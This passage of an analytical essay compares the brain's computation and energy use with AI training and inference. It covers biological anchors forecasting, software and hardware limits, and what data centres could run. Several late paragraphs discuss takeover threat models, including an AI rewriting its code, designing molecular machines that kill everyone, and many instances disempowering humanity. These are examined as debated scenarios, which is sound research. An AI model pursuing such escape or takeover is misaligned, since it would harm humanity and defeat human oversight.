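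However, a hard proof may take many copies of a model running for a long time. If 1,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 each wrote 100 tokens per second for a day, they would use about 1.8×10^21 FLOP. A single brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 21 days to do as many operations, and mathematicians often work on a famous conjecture for years. So even a search on this scale would be consistent with premise 2.

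### Whether the missing abilities need more compute

Models' best scores overstate their reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

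Moonshot AI found a similar weakness using its own test of basic visual perception. Kimi K3 scored 58.5, and no rival model with a published score reached 60. Yet Kimi K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

More compute at run time, at least in the form of longer reasoning, doesn't seem to fix models' weakness on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. If a model loses a detail when it converts an image into tokens, longer reasoning won't recover it. In Kimi K3, the component that converts images has 401 million parameters, about 0.4% of the number active for each token. Developers could make it several times larger with little extra compute, although its training may matter more than its size.

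Acting in the physical world could take more compute than writing text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If a robot ran a model the size of Kimi K3 on ten images per second, with 1,000 tokens per image, it would process 10,000 tokens per second. That would take about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, 100 times as much as the same model uses when writing text. A robot that has to react immediately also can't wait for other users' requests to fill a batch.

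That calculation assumes the full model processes every image. A smaller network could handle balance and movement and use the large one only for difficult decisions, much as people walk without thinking about each step. Success at text-based work therefore doesn't rule out that doing everything a person does requires 10^15 FLOP/s or more, but the requirement depends heavily on the software.

Better training has often improved models without increasing the compute they need per token. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, answered 48.7% of the questions, while Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model with about 12.9 billion active parameters, answered 23.2%. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese financial certification exams, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3, which is the same size.

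The compute used to run a model still matters. Among the nine open models in *JFinBench*, those with more parameters generally scored higher. Every model with an adjustable level of reasoning also did better, and cost more to run, at higher levels. Most plausibly, some of the missing abilities need only better software, and others also need more compute to run. Nothing in these results suggests that they need thousands of times more, but nobody can measure how many operations a system needs before it has been built.

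Learning on the job is the hardest ability to fit into the comparison between brains and AI systems. A person who learns something at work in the morning can use it in the afternoon and may remember it for years. An AI model can keep notes, search a database or reread earlier conversations, but as Olin-Ammentorp points out, these methods don't make lasting changes to the model itself. The main drawback of updating the model's weights would be that copies that learned different things could no longer share the same weights.

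## The cost of learning and of evolution

The brain uses 20 watts to run a mind that evolution and upbringing have already produced. Someone can accept every figure for the brain's power and operations and still object that a machine as efficient as a brain might cost far too much to create. This is the main challenge to premise 5, that people can find or train such machines at a feasible cost.

Running compute is the computation a finished system uses while it works, and training compute is the computation used to produce it. The two are easy to separate for language models because developers usually train the weights first and then leave them fixed. A brain learns while it works, so its training compute depends on when we start counting. The total is about 10^24 FLOP if we start at a person's birth and about 10^41 FLOP if we start with the first animals that had neurons.

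### A lifetime of learning

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allowed about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, for an intelligent person to go from birth to peak productivity. For a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, this gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

20 W × 10^9 s = 2×10^10 J ≈ 5.6 MWh

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about $560. The compute figure is as uncertain as the estimate for the brain, so Carlsmith's full range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The figure also includes everything else the brain does in 32 years, such as keeping the body upright.

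Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so we rely on outside estimates. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, quotes a chatbot's summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The estimates are about 5×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. The table also includes a data centre that draws a gigawatt for 100 days, as a generous guess at the largest training run of 2026.

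| | Compute | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 MWh |
| GPT-5 | 5×10^25 FLOP | 14 GWh |
| GPT-4.5 | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than 28 GWh |
| A gigawatt for 100 days | 9×10^27 FLOP | 2,400 GWh |

The figures for machines assume Sharma's sustained efficiency of 10^12 FLOP/J. The older chips behind the 2025 models probably used more energy.

By these estimates, training GPT-4.5 took at least 100 times as much compute as a person's upbringing and 5,000 times as much energy. The remaining factor of 50 is the difference in efficiency between a chip and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The energy gap is smaller if we count the whole body and the food system behind it, which at about a kilowatt use 280 MWh over the same 32 years, a hundredth of what GPT-4.5 used.

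A company also trains a model only once, however many copies it runs, while every person has to grow up separately. By age 32, the brains of 5,000 people have used 28 GWh. A model trained with that much energy has used less per worker if its copies do more work than those 5,000 people. The model from the gigawatt run would have to do the work of about 430,000 people to match their energy use per worker. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that run would cost $240 million, which is less than the chips would cost and which a large company could easily afford. Premise 5 therefore holds for the kinds of models that companies already train, but it is unclear whether a machine with all of a person's abilities would cost vastly more to train.

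### Learning from fewer words

A person who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 530 million words in 20 years, and most people probably take in fewer. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimates would take a person 3,000 years to read. Some developers now use 30 trillion tokens or more. At two tokens per word, 30 trillion tokens is nearly 30,000 times as much text as the person takes in over those 20 years.

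Game-playing systems show a similar gap. Professional players of StarCraft or Dota train for a few years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, and OpenAI's Dota program played for the equivalent of 7,000 years.

Models make up for some of this by using less compute on each word. By a common rule, training takes six FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model the size of Kimi K3 uses about 6×10^11 FLOP on a token. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 3×10^14 FLOP in the time it takes to read one. Training the model still takes a lot of compute because it needs so many examples.

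Counting words exaggerates the difference. People also learn by seeing and touching. At Carlsmith's figure of 36 gigabits per second, the retina alone takes in thousands of times as much raw data in 20 years as 30 trillion tokens contain. Most of that data is repetitive, though, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without it. Models also learn much more than any one person, including dozens of languages and the basics of most professions, so some of the extra text goes toward that breadth.

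Even so, people need far fewer examples than machines do to learn something new. This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough figure that machines use 100,000 times as much computation for the same learning. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, training it might take only as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find a learning method that good.

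### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based six estimates on biology, called them anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes a multiple of one upbringing | 10^28 | 5% |
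| Neural network, short horizon | Each lesson takes seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each lesson takes minutes to days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each lesson takes weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all animal brains have computed | 10^41 | 10% |

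The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor starts at 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra raised it a thousandfold, to 10^27, because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also compared an upbringing to manufacturing a product rather than running it, and Christiano had found in a brief study that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts but take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra then discounted the lowest values, reasoning that some company would already have built a transformative model if so little compute were enough, and this moved the median to 10^28.

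The three neural-network anchors use a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

Cotra assumed a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, with about 3×10^14 parameters. She estimated the number of lessons from how data needs had grown with model size. The length of a lesson, which she calls the effective horizon, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. Feedback is immediate for predicting the next word but might take years for running a company. Cotra considered the effective horizon her largest uncertainty, and it accounts for the gap between 10^31 and 10^38.

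For the evolution anchor, she took 10^16 seconds as the time since the first neurons appeared, roughly 600 million years ago. Very small animals are so numerous that she modeled the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

At 10^12 FLOP/J, repeating that much computation would take 10^29 joules, as much energy as humanity now uses in about 160 million years. If building a mind required all of that computation, premise 5 would be false for any foreseeable technology.

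### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects all such anchors because brains and machines use computation in different ways. He argues by analogy with energy. The brain uses 20 watts, but it would be silly to predict that general AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know how differently neurons and chips use power. He argues that comparing operations would seem just as silly if we knew how a brain and a future AI use them.

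A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain can take only about 100 sequential steps in a moment, while a chip can take a billion. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parallel machines by simulating each in turn, but the slow machines generally can't work as quickly through a long chain in which each step depends on the last. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a skilled designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain.

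He also says that the evolution figure was bound to be too high. It appealed to people because it described a way to get a mind without knowing how to design one. As researchers learn more, the minimum compute required by known methods should fall, so an estimate that assumes today's method will usually be too high. He mentioned mixture-of-experts, the design that Kimi K3 and most other large models now use, as an example of an idea that might reduce the compute needed, though he didn't expect much from it.

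The objection is a good reason not to treat 10^24 or 10^41 as a forecast. It does less damage to the argument that the brain shows some amount of compute is enough for general intelligence. But it does count against reading the lifetime figure as the amount of compute at which training must soon succeed. Yudkowsky doesn't dismiss biology entirely. *Biological Anchors* describes him as holding that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution's blind search and the learning done in a childhood.

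### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra combined her anchors with predictions about spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. In a 2022 summary, Epoch AI gives the resulting probability of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

Those dates now look late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the error mainly to underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, to grow 3.6-fold a year. A review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. Cotra's predictions for spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of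 the predicted 30%.

Cotra had relied mostly on one study of how much compute it took to match a 2012 image classifier. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030.

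Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one number was wrong. The LessWrong reply disagrees, arguing that an anchor based almost entirely on worms should have cast doubt on the process that produced the others, and that averaging several estimates helps only if each is sensible. It also attributes some recent progress to letting models reason for longer before answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one commenter suspected that social pressure had kept the forecast near a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, so Cotra had little choice about which figure to use.

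The dates are a poor test of the anchors because most of the error came from elsewhere. A slightly better test is to convert recent training runs into the compute they would have needed with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 2×10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is past the median of the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%. The gigawatt run in the table would be equivalent to about 6×10^30 FLOP, just below the short-horizon median.

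Models in this range can prove theorems and write software, so training a model to do much of what people can do takes at least ten orders of magnitude less compute than the evolution anchor would suggest. These models don't show that the lifetime anchor was right, because they haven't yet changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Whether evolution counts as training

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes compares training a model with a person's lifetime. He builds on his earlier analogy between the genome and a machine-learning program's code. Evolution wrote the genome as programmers write the code, and the brain built from that genome learns during life as a model trains when the code runs. On this view, evolution corresponds to decades of research on algorithms, which nobody includes in a model's training compute.

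The small size of the genome supports him. Cotra puts it at 750 megabytes. Cannell's figure for the brain's synapses is 125 terabytes, about 170,000 times as much. The genome is too small to store French, chess or the layout of a particular town, so the brain must learn these after birth.

But a short program can still be hard to find. The key to an encrypted file may be only 32 bytes long, yet guessing it could take longer than the age of the universe. Evolution may have found a learning method that fits easily in the genome but took an enormous search to discover.

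Cotra thinks natural selection probably improved the ability to learn itself. This would explain why dogs can learn to guide blind people and crows can solve puzzles their ancestors never met. Selection could have acted on the brain's layout, motives, attention and the way its synapses change. Testing each variant took about a generation, because better learning benefits an animal over months or years. If engineers have to find a comparable method by trial and error, their tests may be slow too, which is why she gave some weight to long horizons.

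The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that DNA encodes much of what animals can do and that human brains have circuits ready to learn language, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works. In his lecture slides, he says that the brain comes "mostly prepackaged". He gives the example of Koko, a gorilla who learned about 1,000 signs but no grammar. People spent years teaching her, so the right upbringing wasn't enough without a human brain. Zador also thinks that animals learn about as well as people do, but that people start with better assumptions, which they get from their culture.

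Byrnes can accept most of this, because his analogy already treats the genome as essential code. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets its goals and rewards. Evolution had to supply the second part, and engineers would need some substitute for it. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it would be to replace.

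Cotra's genome anchor estimates the cost of training by assuming that engineers could search through programs as compact as the genome. By her figures, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost only two or three million dollars in 2020, if a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain was big enough. She estimated $200 million for an ordinary neural network. Nobody had built a model that learned games that fast, despite various attempts, and she took this as evidence that searching for a compact program isn't that easy.

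The total computation evolution used is a poor estimate of the compute needed to develop general intelligence. Cotra points out that the size of animal populations depended on food and territory, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. Many animals also lived or died by luck, so survival was a noisy test of intelligence. Engineers can test for the ability they want and discard failures early. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than evolution used in a second by Cotra's estimate, and produced far more skill than a second of evolution did.

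Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), checked Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP against the energy available to animals. They converted that energy into operations at the human rate and got upper limits of 2×10^40 and 6×10^40 FLOP, slightly below her figure. This supports the rough size of her figure, but it doesn't show how much of the computation was necessary. Her figure could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

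The lifetime figure also omits what people inherit through culture. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, and each used 10^24 FLOP, human brains have performed up to 10^35 FLOP in total. Children get some of the results, such as algebra, from parents, teachers and books, and language models get them by training on what people have written, so neither has to repeat the original computation.

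The lifetime figure is therefore the better guide to how much compute training takes once someone has a learning method as good as the brain's. Researchers have already found methods that teach machines language, mathematics and programming with a tiny fraction of evolution's compute, but none that learns new work from as few examples as a person needs. Such a method could come from a few good ideas or from a search that takes a huge amount of compute, and we can't tell which from the size of the genome.

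### How much better software could get

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the lifetime figure to estimate how much further software could improve. It concludes that software alone could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, labels the paper a rough research note.

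Forethought projected that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If a computation in GPT-6 is about as useful as one in a brain, matching the brain's training efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more for improving on the brain, based on a paper by Davidson and Houlden, for an estimated total of 9 to 15 with a midpoint of 12. There is room to improve on the brain because people spend little of their lives in focused study, learn little from much of what they experience, and can share what they know only through slow language. The constraints on evolution also leave room for improvement.

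The projection of 10^29 FLOP now looks much too high. Forethought assumed that compute would grow about a hundredfold per generation from GPT-4 to GPT-6, as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But by the estimates in the LessWrong essay, GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4. At 10^12 FLOP/J, a run of 10^29 FLOP would take a gigawatt data centre more than three years. If the largest runs of 2026 used 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, they exceed the compute of a human lifetime by three or four orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of the total falls to 10 or 11 orders of magnitude.

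A smaller gap may not mean that the limit is closer than Forethought believed. If a model reaches the expected ability with less compute, some of the predicted software gains have already happened. If the model is less able than a person, the comparison understates the gap, because the model would need more training to catch up. Forethought acknowledges that GPT-6 might be more or less useful per computation than a brain.

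The gap depends as much on the estimate for a human lifetime as on the one for GPT-6. With Carlsmith's range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime, the gap to a model trained on 10^28 FLOP could be two to six orders of magnitude. More than half of the 12 orders of magnitude come from Davidson and Houlden's addition, which depends on judgments about how much better than the brain a learner could be. People learn with 10^24 FLOP, if that estimate for the brain is right, but no existing system has demonstrated the further gains.

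Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of possible software improvement also apply to training. They don't imply that a trained system could run on a trillionth of the compute, because a system that learns from very few examples may still need a large network to use what it has learned. They also exclude the effort of finding better software. If evolution needed an enormous search to find the brain's way of learning, some of the improvement may take great effort to reach.

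## What fraction of available computation a human-level mind would use

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a human-level mind, such a mind would use about a millionth of the computation that physics allows on 20 watts, and an even smaller share of the computing capacity of the AI chips that companies have already installed. Nobody has built a machine near the physical limit, so only the second comparison is with existing hardware, and those chips are mostly in use for other work.

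### Four meanings of "available"

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in units of NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* defines one H100-equivalent as that chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, or 4×10^22 FLOP/s. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million in Epoch AI's latest estimate, or 3×10^21 FLOP/s.

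For the energy that people could capture on Earth, the table uses Sharma's round figure of 10^16 watts of sunlight and a sustained efficiency of 10^12 FLOP/J. The 20-watt row assumes that each operation erases 8 bits.

| What counts as available | FLOP/s | Share for a mind at 10^15 FLOP/s | Share at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling on 20 W | 10^21 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
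| Largest data centre | 3×10^21 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| All AI chips, March 2026 | 4×10^22 | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| Sunlight on Earth, with present chips | 10^28 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

All of these shares are tiny, even at the top of Carlsmith's range, and they would stay tiny unless that range were far too low. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that a mind needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, one mind would use the entire 20-watt ceiling, a third of Colossus 2 and a fortieth of the world's AI chips. Present hardware is also far from the physical limit. Colossus 2 draws more than a gigawatt but performs only about three times as many operations per second as physics would allow on 20 watts.

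The two middle rows use peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. Power use offers a rough check. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) reports a Stanford University estimate of 29.6 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2025. At 1 kilowatt per mind, the figure for present chips at sustained efficiency, that would power about 30 million minds, compared with the 40 million calculated from peak speeds.

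Humanity's entire energy use, about 2×10^13 watts, would power 20 billion minds at 1 kilowatt each. Sharma assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per brain and so gets 2 billion, which is fewer than the number of people alive. He concludes that physical capacity isn't what limits machine thinking, since data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. That is true of present demand, but providing one brain-equivalent at his figure for each of 10 billion people would take half of present energy use even with chips ten times as efficient as today's, or 5% with chips 100 times as efficient.

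### One data centre, counted in minds

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power, the most that its computing hardware can draw, as of November 2026. At the Landauer bound, that power would allow about 3×10^29 bit erasures per second. The number of minds it could run depends on the efficiency we assume.

| Assumed efficiency | Power per mind | Minds on 946 MW |
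|---|---|---|
| Present chips, each mind changing all its own weights | 1.1 MW | about 860 |
| Present chips, identical copies sharing weights | 1 kW | about 950,000 |
| Human brain | 20 W | about 47 million |
| Landauer bound, 8 bits erased per operation | 2.4×10^-5 W | about 40 trillion |

The figure of 47 million is therefore a comparison of wattage, and present chips couldn't run that many minds. Even 950,000 minds running day and night would work as many hours as 4 million people with 40-hour weeks. But they would all be copies of one mind, because the estimate of 1 kilowatt per mind assumes that they share weights. If each kept learning by changing all its weights, the largest data centre in the world could hold fewer minds than there are people in a secondary school.

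Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which increases every count in the table by about a third. It says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Data centres typically run at 60% to 80% of their capacity, and cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50% to the IT power.

### Room for better chips and more of them

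In March 2025, Forethought expected hardware to become about two orders of magnitude more efficient within present chip technology, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a 200-fold improvement is possible. If sustained efficiency rose as much as peak efficiency, a mind that now needs 1 kilowatt would need 5 watts, less than a human brain uses.

Cannell is less optimistic. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says that fully closing the gap with the brain will require hardware that imitates it more directly. Both views could be right if arithmetic keeps needing less energy but moving data does not.

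For the more distant limit, Forethought starts from the Landauer bound and assumes 10 erasures per 8-bit operation, slightly more than the minimum of 8:

3×10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3×10^19 FLOP/J

Chips in 2025 reached about 10^13 FLOP/J at peak, so efficiency could still improve by a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought reports this as about 6. The assumption of 10 erasures is optimistic. With the 512 erasures of Carlsmith's multiplier design, the possible improvement falls to 4.8 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could instead increase it.

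Forethought also estimates how many more chips people could make and power. It puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and assumes the share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought reports as about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output would add about 9 more orders of magnitude.

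AI already uses nearly 1% of the world's electricity, based on the Stanford estimate of 29.6 gigawatts, so its share could grow only about 25-fold before reaching 20%, the middle of Forethought's range. That lowers the total possible growth to just under 5 orders of magnitude, only a small change, because most of the growth would come from covering large parts of the Earth with solar panels.

Better chips and more of them could increase the world's AI computation by about 11 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds its estimate of 12 orders of magnitude from software, for a total of 23. It sets aside human constraints and warns that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches physical limits. The estimates therefore describe how far growth could go but give little indication of its speed.

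### Whether energy would hold AI back

Cannell uses the brain's efficiency to argue against Yudkowsky's scenario for AI takeover. As Cannell describes it, an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, then designs molecular machines and kills everyone within days or even hours. Cannell replies that such a system would have little or no room to improve itself this way if the brain's hardware and methods are already near the practical limit. He expects human-level AI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence to need far more. He still thinks machines will become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power.

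Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter said that a bird may fly further per calorie than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. A machine could likewise be much less efficient than a brain and still do far more.

Cannell estimated in 2023 that a one-gigawatt power station could run about a million GPUs, but that NVIDIA made fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year and that the data centre would probably cost over $100 billion. He said that with hardware as efficient as the brain, the same station could support 100 million minds, though this would require enormous progress. Habryka thought Cannell had conceded that energy is not a bottleneck, because if one power station is enough, the bottlenecks are algorithms and chip production.

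Chip supply has since grown far beyond Cannell's figures. By the end of 2025, the world had 3.4 million of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, according to Epoch AI. Gigawatt data centres now exist and cost less than half what he expected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and $39.3 billion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that $2,000 a year per agent would be a negligible cost for a human-level AI. Cannell replied that renting business-grade GPUs would cost closer to $20,000 a year. At that price, machines would have little or no advantage in low-paid physical work and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming or research. He also expected GPU prices to rise sharply as soon as AI could do such jobs, until manufacturers caught up with demand.

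Byrnes argued that even a server using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage. It would draw 20 kilowatts, costing $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But electricity is a small part of the total cost. The New Carlisle data center cost about $38,000 per kilowatt of IT power. If the equipment runs continuously for five years, that adds about 87 cents an hour per kilowatt, almost nine times the price of the electricity.

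| Machine | Electricity per hour | Data centre per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW, sharing weights with other copies | $0.10 | $0.87 | about $1 |
| 20 kW, as in Byrnes's example | $2 | $17 | about $19 |
| 1.1 MW, changing all its own weights | $110 | $950 | about $1,060 |

Byrnes is right that energy would not make the 20-kilowatt server uneconomic. But at $19 an hour, the server would cost more than many low-paid workers and less than most programmers in rich countries, which is closer to Cannell's view. Byrnes also said that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them, and these prices support that claim. The 1-kilowatt machine would be cheaper than almost any worker, while the 1.1-megawatt machine would be worth running only for exceptionally valuable work.

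Cannell largely agreed with Byrnes about the first human-level systems, but argued that energy matters more for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and for superintelligence. By his figure, the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough for at most 250 million machines that draw 20 kilowatts each. Another participant inferred that energy would stop runaway growth at about the combined intelligence of human civilisation until the machines could build more power stations. Kokotajlo objected that energy is a poor measure of what a group can do, since SpaceX's employees can build rockets and the same number of schoolchildren, who use about as many calories, cannot.

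By the end of his exchange with Habryka, Cannell said that the main question was how much room remains in software and in how abilities grow with compute, provided that AI has no easy way to build molecular-scale computers far more efficient than brains. Energy efficiency is central to that condition, but it matters much less to whether AI companies can run millions of human-level systems on ordinary chips.

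### From many minds to decisive capability

Habryka's claim goes beyond the cost of running AI. He thinks a factory-sized brain could easily outcompete or destroy humanity. This also assumes that enough human-level thinking adds up to an overwhelming advantage. The human brain is not direct evidence for this, because it shows only what one mind can do on 20 watts.

Cannell doubted that even 100,000 instances of a GPT-5-scale model could easily disempower humanity. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. At 100 tokens per second each, that is enough for 5 million to 200 million instances. As Cannell predicted, nothing like a takeover has followed. This is a weak test of his view, however, because these models lack some human abilities, including learning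 on the job, and most instances answer separate requests instead of pursuing a common goal.

Nobody knows how much a group gains from each additional mind. A million minds would achieve a million times as much as one if output grew in proportion to their number, but only a thousand times as much if it grew with the square root. Identical copies might do worse than a million different people, because they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But they could divide up work without training each other, and a useful change to the shared weights would improve all of them at once.

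AI companies evidently still find extra agents worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. This measures usage rather than discoveries, so research could be speeding up by much less.

Running more copies of a mind on extra hardware is easier than running one copy faster. Cannell argued that a million GPUs would run more copies of a brain-sized network but wouldn't make one copy a thousand times faster, because each step has to wait for data to move. Smaller networks can run faster. At 100 tokens per second, a model already produces text 15 to 30 times as fast as a person speaks, depending on how many tokens a word takes. A group of such systems might finish a year's reading and writing in a few weeks.

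Training one enormous mind could be much harder than training many human-level ones. Developers of language models usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, so the training compute grows with the square of the size. One commenter on Cannell's essay assumed that a human-level model takes 10^28 FLOP to train. A model 10,000 times larger would then take 10^36 FLOP. All the AI chips of March 2026, running at peak speed, would need about 800,000 years to train it. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute required, but developers would probably have very large numbers of human-level systems long before they could train a single model that large.

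Work outside the computer may also limit what fast or numerous minds can achieve. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. Machines that thought infinitely fast would still take 20 days, making the project only five times faster. They could gain more by choosing better experiments or running many at once, but the experiments would need laboratories, materials and often more computing. The limit is weakest in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, and strongest where researchers must wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. If the machines lack data, more thinking may not replace the missing measurements.

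Chip supply is the easiest of these constraints to measure. The world's capacity to run a given model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. Someone who wanted a million human-level minds would therefore have to outbid existing users. Epoch AI found that manufacturers in 2025 were short mainly of fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit, rather than of processors.

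Energy would again become a serious constraint if there were billions of human-level minds. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, it would grow from enough for 40 million minds in March 2026 to enough for 8 billion, one for each person, in about five and a half years. At 1 kilowatt each, those minds would need 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's present electricity supply. Chips ten times as efficient would reduce that to 0.8 terawatts, still far more than AI uses today.
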